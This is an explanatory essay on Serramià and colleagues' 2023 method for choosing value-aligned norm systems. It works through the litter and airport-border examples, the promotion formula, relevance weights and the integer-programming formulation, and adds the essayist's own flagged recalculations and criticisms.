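# "Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms" by Marc Serramià and co-authors

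## What problem does the article set out to solve?

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) is an article by Marc Serramia, Manel Rodriguez-Soto and six colleagues in the journal *Minds and Machines*. It presents a method for choosing, from a list of possible rules, the set that best fits the moral values of a society, which can consist of people or software. Most of the authors are computer scientists, and several study multi-agent systems, in which software agents interact and need rules to avoid interfering with each other.

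In *Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues describe a norm as an established pattern of behaviour that a society expects of its members. Norms restrict people, but they also simplify decisions by ruling out some options. The 2023 article uses the word more narrowly, to mean a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action when stated conditions hold, such as "Anyone who finds litter in their way must take it to a bin". A moral value is a standard, such as civility or fairness, by which people call actions good or bad. Unlike a norm, which covers one action in one kind of situation, a value is abstract and applies nearly everywhere.

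The litter rule comes from the motivating example in *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind much of the article. Two agents travel from home to work each day, and one finds garbage blocking the path. Throwing it aside is quick but may hurt the other agent, while carrying it to a bin hurts nobody but may make the agent late. Civility favours the bin and timeliness favours throwing, so the right rule depends on which value the society ranks higher. In the thesis, an individualist society would let agents throw the garbage aside and accept the inconvenience to others, while a collectivist society would have them use the bin. Putting timeliness first also seems reasonable if the agents work for an emergency service.

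That case can be settled without a computer, but computing the answer becomes useful when there are many rules and they interfere with one another. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) give the example of Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where citizens help draft laws. By November 2017 it had completed 11 consultations, which had produced 1,411 proposed articles. Some proposals on such a site will contradict each other (rules that open up data and rules that protect privacy, for instance), and others will repeat each other in more general or more specific words. Even twenty candidate norms give more than a million possible subsets. Serramia and colleagues put another motive first in their abstract, which is that legislators may well have ethics in mind when they write rules but only sometimes consider moral values explicitly. A method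 that needs those values as input at least requires someone to state them.

### The designer's point of view

Serramià and colleagues take the position of a policy-maker or system designer who regulates a whole society. This person supplies a list of candidate rules, or norms, and a value system, which is a set of moral values ranked by importance, with ties allowed. A norm system is any subset of the candidates, and it is sound if it contains no two incompatible norms and no norm that a more general one makes redundant. The method looks for the sound norm system that best fits the value system.

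The authors assume that the designer already knows what the society values and that every candidate norm is beneficial in some way. They leave to others the questions of how an individual agent reasons about what to do and how it learns. They also largely take obedience for granted. The thesis states that agents' actions will align with the society's values when they follow the norms. This condition is easy to meet for software agents whose designer can block forbidden moves, but with people, getting them to follow the norms is most of the difficulty.

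Research on value alignment in AI usually works on the agent itself. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar define value alignment as designing AI systems whose behaviour conforms to a society's moral values and to its preferences among them. Much of the research pursues this through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Several of the article's authors have done such work themselves, using the same litter scene. There the designer gives the agent one reward for reaching its destination and another for civil conduct, then calculates how much weight the second needs so that the best behaviour the agent can learn is to carry the garbage to the bin. The values are built into that agent, so a different agent would need its own training. The 2023 article instead changes the rules and leaves the agents as they are.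 This can work, at least in principle, for agents the designer cannot modify, including humans, and it produces rules that anyone can read. However, it cannot control an agent that ignores the rules, or conduct that no rule covers.

### How norms connect to values

A computer can tell whether a norm fits a value only if someone first specifies how the two are connected. Serramià and colleagues draw on moral philosophy, where they find that actions provide the connection. Norms oblige, permit or prohibit actions, and values are standards for judging actions good or bad. Norms therefore promote or demote values. Throwing litter at somebody's feet is bad by the standard of civility, so a norm that permits it demotes civility and a norm that prohibits it promotes civility. The same two norms have the opposite effects on timeliness.

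The judgement has to cover skipping an action as well as performing it, a point Serramià and co-authors trace to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The thesis explains why with a different case, in which an agent comes upon an accident with injured people and does nothing. In a model that ties values only to the actions agents perform, or to the changes those actions cause, doing nothing harms no value. Serramia Amoros finds it hard to believe that solidarity is unharmed in this case, and concludes that a model of values needs a separate judgement for not acting.

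With both judgements in hand, the article can state when an action calls for which kind of norm:

| Kind of norm | Performing the action is | Skipping the action is |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | good | bad |
| Permission | good | (no condition) |
| Prohibition | bad | good |

Helping at the accident falls under obligation. Cleaning up litter is more awkward. Serramia and colleagues count it as highly praiseworthy by the standard of civility but neutral to skip, since the garbage does not belong to the agent who finds it. Philosophers call such actions supererogatory: good to do, yet beyond what duty requires. Read strictly, then, the rule gives civility a reason to permit cleaning and no reason to oblige it. Yet the candidate norms in the article's own litter example include two obligations to clean, and the scoring formula credits both of them with promoting civility. The arithmetic is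 more lenient than the rule it grew out of. (This follows from comparing the rule with the formula; it is not a published objection.)

Norms can be linked to values through states of the world as well as through actions. Serramià and colleagues object that researchers often use the idea that norms promote values without defining it mathematically, with one exception, *Value alignment* by Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021). By their account, *Value alignment* represents values as preferences over states of the world, and a norm aligns with a value to the extent that the changes it affects lead to states preferred under that value. Applied to litter, that approach would assess whether the street ends up cleaner and the travellers unhurt, while Serramià and colleagues assess whether the regulated action is itself civil. Their approach requires much less of the designer, who can rely on people's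 judgements of actions, collected by survey, and needs no model of how the society will behave once a norm is in force. But judgements of single actions can't account for side effects, such as a bin that overflows because everyone carries their litter to it.

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra also start from consequences, but they generate the norms automatically. The method of the 2023 article can only select norms from a supplied list, so it cannot find the best rule if the designer never thought of it.

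### From border control to survey data

The article is the latest in a series that began by choosing rules partly on cost. *Automating Decision Making to Help Establish Norm-Based Regulations*, an extended abstract by Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues for a 2017 conference on multi-agent systems, considered an authority choosing rules for an airport border. The authority could let everyone cross freely, oblige everyone to register a passport, or oblige everyone to fill in a form. Two narrower rules required the form only from locals or only from visitors. The program that selected the rules had to respect the relations between them and stay within a budget of 5 units. Within those limits, it traded low cost against representation power, a score for how much of the original list the chosen rules stand for. It did not consider whether any of the rules was right. Free crossing cost nothing,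 passport registration 2 and the general form 5, and the program chose free crossing. When the authors raised the cost of free crossing to 6, supposing that unchecked borders might cause political trouble with neighbouring countries, the program chose passport registration instead.

However, a longer manuscript under the same title, which Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues posted in March 2017, had already listed moral values in its abstract as a further criterion beside representation power and cost. The published abstract left them out, but in 2018 Serramia and colleagues made them the main contribution of a full paper. The decision-maker now also supplied, for every norm and every value, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the norm supports the value. A convention of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, for example, supports respect. In the airport example, free crossing received 1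 for free movement and −1 for safety, while all the obligations received −1 for free movement and 1 for safety.

The worked example shows how easily such numbers can give bad results. With free movement ranked above safety, and values as the only criterion, the 2018 paper reports two equally good answers, which combine free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors. It is odd to let everybody cross freely and then require some of them to fill in a form. Both answers also score worse than free crossing alone under the paper's own formula for value support, because the obligation loses as much as the permission gains and the pair adds up to zero. This is a recalculation from the printed numbers, not a published correction.

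Serramia and two of the co-authors, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, later abandoned numerical scoring in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). They wrote that degrees of promotion are hard to ascertain, and that turning qualitative information into figures invites errors and biases. They added that the 2018 scoring could favour a value promoted by many norms over one that people rank higher. Their new method uses only rankings and whether or not each norm promotes a value. They also corrected the airport example by making free crossing incompatible with every obligation.

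The 2021 thesis contains both the numerical and the ranking-based approaches and presents them as tools for decision-makers who have different information. Serramia Amoros credits Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of the 2023 article, with first thinking of value-aligned norm selection, and Rodriguez-Soto with the knowledge of philosophy that led to the definition of moral values. That definition and the derivation of promotion from judgements of actions are the 2023 article's main theoretical advances over the earlier conference papers, but both are already in the thesis. The article's most notable addition to the thesis is the case study on real survey answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic.

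In 2018, the designer had to decide directly how far each norm promotes each value. With the derivation, the designer instead judges the action, once for doing it and once for skipping it, and the formula calculates the scores for obliging, permitting and prohibiting it. This does not resolve the complaint from 2020, since the designer still has to put numbers on moral opinions. But the numbers now measure something ordinary people can understand, which is how good or bad it is to do the action, and the scores for different norms about the same action can no longer contradict one another.

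The thesis's opening diagram is a small example of the trouble with assigning promotion by hand. It includes a norm against hurting another agent with thrown garbage and marks it as neutral towards civility, on the grounds that nobody gets hurt but the path stays dirty. But hurting someone is surely uncivil, so by the rule in the table, prohibiting it promotes civility. Here too, the inconsistency is an inference from the article's rule, not a published criticism.

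In moving to a cleaner theory, Serramià and colleagues leave out three parts of the 2018 model: costs, representation power and substitutable norms. Costs are the most serious omission for a public authority, because they changed the answer in the first airport example. A designer can remove a rule that is too expensive by itself from the list of candidates, but the method cannot handle several rules that are affordable individually but too expensive together. Substitutable norms are rules that do the same job, like registering a passport and filling in a form that asks for the passport's details. The earlier models ruled out enacting both. The 2023 model has no such relation, so if both rules score well, it will impose both on every traveller unless the designer lists the pair as incompatible.

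## How does the article turn moral judgements into scores for norms?

Serramià and colleagues explain their formula with a reduced version of the litter scene, the "public civility game", in which an agent can kick litter aside or clean it up. The model pairs every action with the conditions under which an agent can perform it, and they call the set of these pairs the action domain. The example has two conditions (the agent sees litter; litter is in front of the agent) and three pairs: kicking aside litter that is in the way, cleaning up litter that is in the way, and cleaning up any litter the agent sees.

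A norm attaches one of three operators to such a pair: Obl for obligation, Per for permission or Prh for prohibition. The designer in the example proposes three candidate norms:

- Per(kick litter aside)
- Obl(clean litter in the way)
- Obl(clean all litter seen)

Three actions and three operators give nine possible norms. The designer has left out six, including a ban on kicking and a permission to clean.

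### Scoring the actions

For each value, the designer gives every action two numbers between −1 and 1. The first, α⁺, measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the second, α⁻, how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Negative numbers stand for blame. In the article a moral value consists of nothing more than this pair of functions, so two designers who both speak of civility but score the actions differently are working with two different values. The example uses these scores:

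| Action | Civility α⁺ | Civility α⁻ | Timeliness α⁺ | Timeliness α⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Clean litter in the way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean all litter seen | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Kicking rubbish scores −1 for civility because the rubbish can spread, block someone else's path or hurt them. Cleaning up all the rubbish in sight is more civil than clearing only what is in the way, but it takes longer.

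The scores must satisfy the condition α⁺ × α⁻ ≤ 0, so doing and skipping an action cannot both be praiseworthy, or both blameworthy, with respect to the same value. Either score can be zero, and α⁻ need not be the negative of α⁺, according to a footnote in the article. For civility, for instance, cleaning up litter in the way scores 0.8, and leaving it there scores 0 rather than −0.8. The condition applies only within one value, so an action's scores for civility and timeliness can have opposite signs.

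It does rule out dilemmas inside a single value. Someone who has promised the same evening to two friends wrongs the second by going to the first one's dinner, and wrongs the first by staying away. By the standard of keeping promises, both options deserve blame, and the model has no way to record that. (The example is an illustration of the condition's effect, not a published objection.)

Serramià and co-authors offer these numbers only as possible ones, and the scores can easily change. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros gave carrying litter to the bin the top score of 1 for civility. In the article it gets 0.8, presumably because the list now includes a more demanding act that deserves the top score. This sensitivity is normal for judgements of good and bad, according to Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, which applies philosophical work on moral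 categories to the design of artificial agents. In the standard account they summarise, an act's goodness depends on the alternatives and comes in degrees, and an act can be neutral, whereas every act is either right or wrong, without degrees and regardless of the alternatives.

The difficult step in the model is getting from the α scores, which concern good and bad, to obligations and prohibitions, which concern right and wrong.

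Knoks and Slavkovik also separate morality from prudence, which concerns an individual's own interests. By this distinction, timeliness seems prudential, because it serves the agent's own interest in arriving on time. Serramià and colleagues count it as moral by likening it to achievement, one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values. The formula treats all values alike, so anything the designer lists as a moral value, even convenience, can outweigh the others.

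### From judgements to promotion

The promotion function π takes a value and a norm and returns a number between −1 and 1. The number is positive if the norm promotes the value and negative if the norm demotes it. Before choosing a formula, Serramià and colleagues list the properties that any promotion function must have. All the scores in the table are for the same action and value.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
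|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Only the operator and the two judgements matter | π is a function of the operator, α⁺ and α⁻ |
| Coherence | Obligation and permission never pull in opposite directions; prohibition never pulls the same way as either | π(Per) × π(Obl) ≥ 0; π(Obl) × π(Prh) ≤ 0; π(Per) × π(Prh) ≤ 0 |
| Neutrality | Norms about a neutral action are neutral | If α⁺ = α⁻ = 0, then π = 0 |
| Pursuit of the praiseworthy | Obliging or permitting a good act never demotes the value; prohibiting it never promotes it | If α⁺ > 0, then π(Obl) ≥ 0, π(Per) ≥ 0, π(Prh) ≤ 0 |
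| Avoidance of the blameworthy | The reverse holds for a bad act, and obliging it is at least as bad as permitting it | If α⁺ < 0, then π(Obl) ≤ π(Per) ≤ 0 and π(Prh) ≥ 0 |

These are weak requirements. A function that returned zero for every norm would meet them all. They also leave a gap at actions that are neutral to perform but blameworthy to skip, such as paying a debt. Only the dependence and coherence conditions apply there, and a function could satisfy both while rewarding a ban on repayment. The thesis closes the gap by requiring π to be continuous, so that the signs for slightly praiseworthy acts carry over to neutral ones, but the article drops that requirement. (Both points follow from the definitions and are not published objections.)

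The formula that the authors then adopt avoids these absurdities. They call it the linear promotion function:

- π(Obl) = (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- π(Per) = ε × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- π(Prh) = −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

An obligation's score is the average of how good the action is to do and how bad it is to skip. If helping at an accident is fully praiseworthy and walking past is fully blameworthy, a norm obliging people to help scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and a norm forbidding them to help scores −1. A permission's score is the obligation's score multiplied by ε, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. At 0 a permission scores 0, and at 1 it scores the same as the obligation.

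The litter example sets ε to 1. For the obligation to clean litter in the way, the civility score is (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4 and the timeliness score (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5. The other candidates follow in the same way:

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Per(kick litter aside) | −1 | 1 |
| Obl(clean litter in the way) | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Obl(clean all litter seen) | 0.5 | −1 |

Cleaning all litter has the highest possible α⁺ for civility, but obliging agents to do it scores only 0.5, because α⁺ is averaged with the zero for not doing it. The same norm loses a full point on timeliness. With ε at 1, permitting agents to kick litter lowers the civility score as much as obliging them to, which seems harsh, since many agents might never use the permission. An ε of 0.5 would halve both that loss and the gain in timeliness.

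This layout lets anyone see why a norm did well or badly. Knoks and Slavkovik want designers to prefer methods that can justify an overall moral verdict by the considerations that feed into it. They find it strange that the usual reward signal in reinforcement learning is a single number, which allows an action to be good in only one respect. In the article, each value is a separate respect in which an action can be good.

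### Good to do, but not wrong to skip

A side effect of the formula is that a permission can never score higher than both the obligation and the prohibition of the same action. If s is the total for obliging an action, found by multiplying each value's score by the weight from its rank and adding the results, then permitting the action totals εs and prohibiting it totals −s, because only the factor in front changes. When s is positive, the obligation beats the permission, or ties with it if ε is exactly 1. When s is negative, the prohibition scores highest. The article advises designers to raise ε if they want to favour permissions, but even the highest setting produces only a tie with an obligation to do the same thing. A permission can win outright only if the designer leaves that obligation off the list or something else rules it out.

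The same sum reveals what the litter list lacks. With the article's weights, kicking litter aside has an s of −1, so a norm against kicking would total 1, far above any of the three candidates. (These are calculations from the published formula and numbers, not published objections.)

The side effect is a problem for the example of cleaning up litter in the way. Under the article's own rule, civility is a reason to permit this supererogatory act but not to make it obligatory. But the formula gives the obligation a score of 0.4 and the permission a score of 0.4ε.

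Philosophers have argued about acts of this kind for a long time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern debate began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". Urmson pointed to acts such as throwing oneself on a grenade to save others, which did not fit the usual division into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. In Roderick Chisholm's scheme, the three usual classes are:

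- good to do and bad not to do
- neither good to do nor bad not to do
- bad to do and good not to do

Heroic acts need a fourth category, for acts that are good to do but not bad to leave undone. Luther and Calvin attacked the idea of doing more than duty requires, because they thought no human being could do even that much.

The two α scores can represent the fourth class with a positive α⁺ and an α⁻ of zero. But the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so it treats an optional kindness with scores of 0.8 and 0 the same as a modest duty with scores of 0.4 and −0.4.

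Serramia Amoros raised the central objection to the same formula in the thesis, two years before the article. Taking care of litter found in the street is good, Serramia Amoros argues there, but "we would hardly expect it to be compulsory". Giving to charity is the other example: it is praiseworthy under the value of solidarity, but nobody may be forced to do it. The thesis therefore defines a second type of function, the supererogatory promotion function. Where an action is good to do and neutral to skip, this function must give a positive score to permitting it and exactly zero to making it obligatory. The 2023 article presents only the linear function.

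The article could have avoided this, because its general definition allows a different formula. The definition requires permission to score at least as well as obligation for blameworthy acts but sets no order between them for praiseworthy ones. For any action that is at least neutral to perform and no better than neutral to skip, a revised formula could score obligation as −α⁻, the blame for skipping the action, and permission as α⁺, the praise for doing it. The linear formula would still cover everything else. All the properties in the table would still hold, as would the thesis's continuity requirement. For civility, obliging agents to clean litter in their way would then score 0, and permitting it would score 0.8. The timeliness scores would not change. With the weights applied, the total for the obligation to clean would drop from 0.3 to −0.5, so the norm the article later selects would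 no longer be worth enacting.

This version is still too generous to permissions. A rescue with an α⁺ of 1 and an α⁻ of −0.9 would come out as optional, although walking away from it is nearly as bad as anything can be. Multiplying the permission's score by ε helps. With ε at 0.5, obligation wins as soon as skipping the act is more than half as blameworthy as doing it is praiseworthy, and ε has a real job: it sets how much blame it takes to turn a good deed into a duty. (The repair is a construction from the article's definition and does not come from the literature.)

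The linear formula has a similar problem with bad acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses acts that are bad to do but not good to refrain from, such as sitting too long over a meal while others wait for the table. If lingering scores −0.4 on consideration for others and not lingering scores 0, then a ban scores 0.2, so the formula recommends it. This, too, is a calculation and not a published objection. Serious examples are hard to find, according to the entry, but the rules of offices and online forums often cover minor discourtesies.

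Praise is also hard to measure because, according to the same entry, it attaches to the person more than to the act. We praise people for doing no more than their duty when they had to overcome fear, and we often don't praise a favour that required no sacrifice. The article defines α⁺ as praiseworthiness, so a designer who takes the word literally may end up scoring courage.

Permissions also pose a practical difficulty. A permission to clean litter changes nothing unless some other rule forbids cleaning. Serramia Amoros therefore reads such permissions as recommendations, which might persuade a few more people to pick up litter. But no function of α⁺ and α⁻ can reflect whether they do.

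### Judging norms by where they lead

Sierra and colleagues build their definition around that kind of effect. In their model, actions lead from one state of the world to another, and each agent's preference under a value is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much better or worse the second state is than the first. A norm matters because it changes which state an action leads to. For example, a worker who receives a salary gains the full amount if there are no taxes, but only 80% of it under a 20% income tax, so the same event leads to a different state.

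To find out how well a norm aligns with a value, one puts the norm in force, follows every possible path through the resulting world, adds up the preference for each step, and divides by the number of steps:

alignment = (sum of preference changes over all steps of all paths) / (total number of steps)

No computer can follow every path in a large world, so the authors sample some at random and limit their length.

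The paper's example is the prisoner's dilemma, played ten times in a row, over 20,000 sampled paths. Two players who cooperate get 6 each, and two who defect get 3 each. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The norms are three tax regimes: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains. One version of the value of equality measures the gap between the players' accumulated gains as a share of the larger one. When one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the graduated tax aligned best with equality in all four set-ups. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third of everybody's gains leaves the gap unchanged as a share of the larger gain. When both players chose at random, their gains tended to even out anyway, and no regime aligned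 clearly better than the others.

It is hard to see how anyone could get that result by judging actions. A survey respondent asked whether paying a flat tax is good by the standard of equality would have to do the calculation to answer well. But the calculation needs a lot of input. The designer must supply the states, the actions, the effect of every norm on every transition, and some account of how the agents behave. Sierra and colleagues assume that all transitions are equally likely, though they admit this is unrealistic. For the litter example, Serramià and colleagues' method needs only twelve numbers and ε.

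The state-based method also requires the designer to put numbers on values. Sierra and colleagues criticised the 2018 norm-selection paper for taking the support that norms give to values as given, but they leave to future work the general question of how the properties of states produce preferences. In their example, they write the preferences by hand, in four versions that range from strict equality to pure self-interest. The results differ between versions, and under pure self-interest no tax regime ever beats having no tax.

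What the state-based definition tends to miss is the difference between two ways of reaching the same state. If an agent kicks litter aside and by luck it slides into the bin, the street is as clean as if the agent had carried it there. Civility would still judge the two acts differently. A designer could write the kick into the description of the state, but would then be judging actions again. Nor does the definition solve the problem of good deeds beyond duty. If obliging everyone to clean makes the streets cleaner, alignment with civility rises, however much the rule demands of people, unless another value such as personal freedom counts against it. (These comparisons are inferences from the two definitions.)

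The linear function also gives a norm the same score regardless of which other norms the designer enacts. If a norm is instead judged by the states it leads to, its value depends on the other norms in force, because they affect the same paths. To separate each norm's contribution, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what one member adds to every possible group.

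## How does the method choose a set of norms, and can the total mislead?

Each promotion score applies to a single norm, but a designer enacts norms together, and some of them conflict. Serramià and colleagues ask the designer to record two kinds of relation between candidate norms. Two norms are incompatible if they cannot both be in force. One norm generalises another if it covers every case the other covers and more. A sound norm system contains no two norms related in either way.

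In the litter example, the permission to kick litter aside is incompatible with both obligations to clean. The obligation to clean all litter in sight generalises the obligation to clean litter in the way, so enacting both would be redundant. A sound norm system can therefore contain at most one of the three candidate norms. The authors list the three systems with one norm each, but the empty system is also sound by their definition, which matters when every candidate scores below zero.

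### Turning a ranking into a total

A value system only ranks the values, but adding up a norm's effects on several values requires weights. The article calls these weights relevance and suggests a formula for them:

relevance of a value = 1 + the sum of the relevances of all lower classes

A class is a group of tied values, and it enters the sum once, however many values it holds. Without ties, the relevances from the bottom up are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each value then weighs one more than all the values below it combined, so a norm that fully promotes the top value and fully demotes all the others still comes out ahead. Ties can remove that protection. If three values share the lowest place, each weighs 1 and the value above them weighs only 2, so a norm that serves those three can beat a norm that serves the top one. (This follows from the formula and is not a published objection.)

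The value alignment score of a norm system Ω multiplies each norm's promotion of each value by that value's relevance and adds up the results:

va(Ω) = Σ π(v, n) × r(v), over every norm n in Ω and every value v

In the litter example civility ranks above timeliness, so civility weighs 2 and timeliness 1:

| Candidate norm | Civility × 2 | Timeliness × 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obl(clean litter in the way) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
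| Obl(clean all litter seen) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Per(kick litter aside) | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The method chooses the obligation to clean up litter that is in the way. If the ranking were reversed, the permission to kick would total 1 and both obligations would have negative totals.

Serramià and colleagues note that there is no universal relevance function. They require only that tied values weigh the same and that a higher value weighs more than a lower one, which leaves the designer a lot of room. Suppose timeliness keeps its weight of 1 and the weight of civility varies. Between 1.25 and 5, the obligation to clean litter in the way wins. Above 5, the obligation to clean everything in sight overtakes it. Between 1 and 1.25, all three candidates have negative totals and the best choice is to enact nothing. Every one of these weights expresses the same ranking, civility before timeliness, so the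 ranking by itself does not settle the answer. (The thresholds are a calculation from the published scores.)

### Finding the best set

With three candidates anyone can read the winner off the table. For longer lists, Serramià and colleagues write the choice as a binary integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each norm nᵢ gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the designer enacts the norm and 0 if not:

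- maximise Σ xᵢ × va({nᵢ})
- subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair that is incompatible or in which one norm generalises the other

For the litter example, with the norms in the order of the table, this becomes:

- maximise 0.3x₁ + 0x₂ − 1x₃
- subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

The solution is x₁ = 1, with all other variables 0. Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi accept problems in this form. Since the total is a sum, the program can calculate each norm's contribution in advance. It excludes norms with negative contributions, and the only hard part is deciding which of the remaining norms to leave out when they conflict.

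Choosing the best set of norms can be very hard. In their 2018 paper, Serramia and colleagues proved that norm selection is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of norms. Their proof starts from the maximum independent set problem, a classic problem in which some points are joined by lines and the goal is to find the largest group of points with no line between any two. The proof turns each point into a norm and each line into an incompatibility, gives all norms the same representation power and cost, and sets a budget large enough for all of them. The best norm system is then the largest independent set, so a fast method for choosing norms would also solve the classic problem quickly. The proof concerns the 2018 model, which includes costs and budgets, but the same construction works for the 2023 model if every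 norm has the same positive score.

The solver performed well in tests. Serramià and colleagues generated 27,000 problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, varying the generalisations, the incompatibilities and the budget, and ran them on an ordinary desktop processor. The hardest problems, which had no generalisations, took on average about 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Generalisations make the search easier because once the solver picks a general norm, it can discard all the more specific norms beneath it.

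Those runs balanced representation power against cost and gave moral values no weight. In a smaller set of tests that included values, the median time for 5,000 norms rose from 199 to 227 seconds when the links between norms and values were random. It was about 191 seconds when 80% of the norms supported the least preferred values, because the solver could discard many of those norms early. No norm in these tests demoted a value. The 2023 article reports no timings, but its model has no budget and fewer kinds of relation, so lists of this size are unlikely to be a problem.

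The designer's work grows faster than these figures show. Someone has to specify which norms conflict and which are redundant, and the 1,411 proposals on the French consultation site form almost a million pairs. In 2018 the authors left finding these relations automatically to future work.

### Many weak norms against one strong one

In *Value-aligned AI*, an undated manuscript, Serramia and colleagues object to their own scoring method because summing scores lets small gains accumulate. They describe "mediocre norms", which neither promote nor demote the most preferred values but earn small positive scores from less preferred ones. Enough of these norms can outweigh a norm that promotes the top value, and if they are incompatible with it, the solver drops the better norm.

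Their 2020 paper on ranking norms gives a worked example that revises the airport border case. Society ranks free movement above safety, so free movement weighs 2 and safety 1. Letting everybody cross freely promotes free movement and scores 2. Requiring a passport, a security check and a customs form are three separate norms, each of which promotes safety and scores 1. These three are compatible with each other but not with free crossing, so the method chooses them, with a total of 3, over free crossing. Serramià and colleagues conclude that the scoring method goes against the society's stated preference.

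The example works only because it leaves out demotion. If each norm also fully demotes the other value, as in the 2018 version, free crossing totals 2 − 1 = 1. Each check totals 1 − 2 = −1, so the three together total −3 and the method chooses free crossing.

Full demotion is an extreme assumption too, since showing a passport hardly abolishes free movement. If each check demotes free movement by an amount d, the three checks total 3 − 6d, which beats free crossing's 1 whenever d is below one third. At d = 0.1 they win by 2.4 to 1. The authors' objection therefore applies to norms that are neutral towards the top value, and also to norms that harm it only a little. (The calculations with demotion are a check on the published example, not a published reply to it.)

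The total is wrong to put three checks ahead of free crossing if people who rank free movement first mean that no amount of safety could make up for losing it. But a large gain in safety may well justify some checks if they mean only that free movement counts for more, case by case. We can't tell from a ranking alone which they mean.

Under either reading, the total also depends on how the designer words the list. Suppose someone replaces the obligation to clean litter in the way with two obligations, one for weekdays and one for weekends. Each regulates the same act, so each would presumably receive the same judgements and score 0.3. Together they total 0.6, although they require nothing more than the original. If the original rule is also on the list, the solver will choose the two new obligations over it. The definitions in the 2018 and 2020 papers prevented this by forbidding the solver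 to select all the direct special cases of a general norm at once. The 2023 definition of soundness omits that condition. This objection, too, comes from comparing the definitions and has not been published. Restoring the condition would add one constraint per general norm, but would not help if the general norm were missing from the list.

### Comparing sets by rank

In 2020, Serramia and colleagues proposed a remedy that works without promotion scores. It ranks norms by how many values they promote in the highest class, and looks at lower classes only to break ties. It compares sets of norms similarly, choosing the set with more norms of the highest rank and using lower ranks only to break ties. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. In the border example, free crossing has one norm of the top rank and the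 three checks have none, so free crossing wins.

To avoid ranking every possible set, the authors translate the comparison back into an integer program. Free crossing gets a weight of 7 and each of the six safety norms on the full list a weight of 1, so that even all six together could not outweigh it. The remedy is thus still a sum, but with weights that depend on how many norms there are at each rank. These weights can become enormous. With ten ranks of 100 norms each, a top norm would weigh more than 10¹⁸, which is beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. (The figure is a calculation from the paper's formula.)

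The remedy's drawback is a principle called order dominance, under which one norm beats any number of lower-ranked norms. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to an airport with four candidate rules. Two of them, letting everyone cross the border and prohibiting baggage scans, promote free movement. The other two, requiring passports and requiring baggage scans, promote safety. If free movement ranks even slightly above safety, the airport ends up with no passport checks and no scans. If the two values tie, four answers are equally good, ranging from no checks to both passport checks and baggage scans.

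The 2021 paper acknowledges that its ranking method cannot represent demotion or different degrees of promotion. Serramia and colleagues suggest that future work look at methods in which strength on one feature can compensate for weakness on another, as a sum already allows. In the litter example, which the paper does not discuss, the ranking method would treat both obligations to clean as equally good because both promote civility, even though cleaning everything in sight takes much more time. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros extended the method with labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, which keeps the comparison by rank but requires more work from the designer.

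### Is the method utilitarian?

The 2023 article uses sums again. In their list of limitations, Serramià and colleagues call the approach "inherently utilitarian" and mention two common criticisms, that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value and that it is narrow to judge norms only by their consequences for values. They don't mention mediocre norms there. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramià and colleagues instead recommend rankings rather than sums, but deny that their scoring method closely implements consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results.

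These descriptions fit different parts of the method. Its inputs are judgements about acts, and a designer may score kicking litter as blameworthy even when it hurts nobody. The manuscript is right to that extent, but the arithmetic resembles utilitarianism because a big enough gain can make up for any loss. Unlike classical utilitarianism, though, it doesn't add up the welfare of individuals.

A designer who objects to unlimited trade-offs could add a floor to the integer program, such as a requirement that the chosen norms must not demote timeliness on balance. This takes one extra constraint for each protected value: Σ xᵢ × π(v, nᵢ) ≥ 0. In the litter example, a floor under timeliness would exclude both obligations to clean, and since the permission to kick has a negative total, the designer would be left with no norm at all. (The floor is a construction from the article's formulas and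 does not appear in it.)

### Where the candidate norms come from

All of this depends on a good list of candidate norms. Serramià and colleagues add that the method suits systems that designers fully control.

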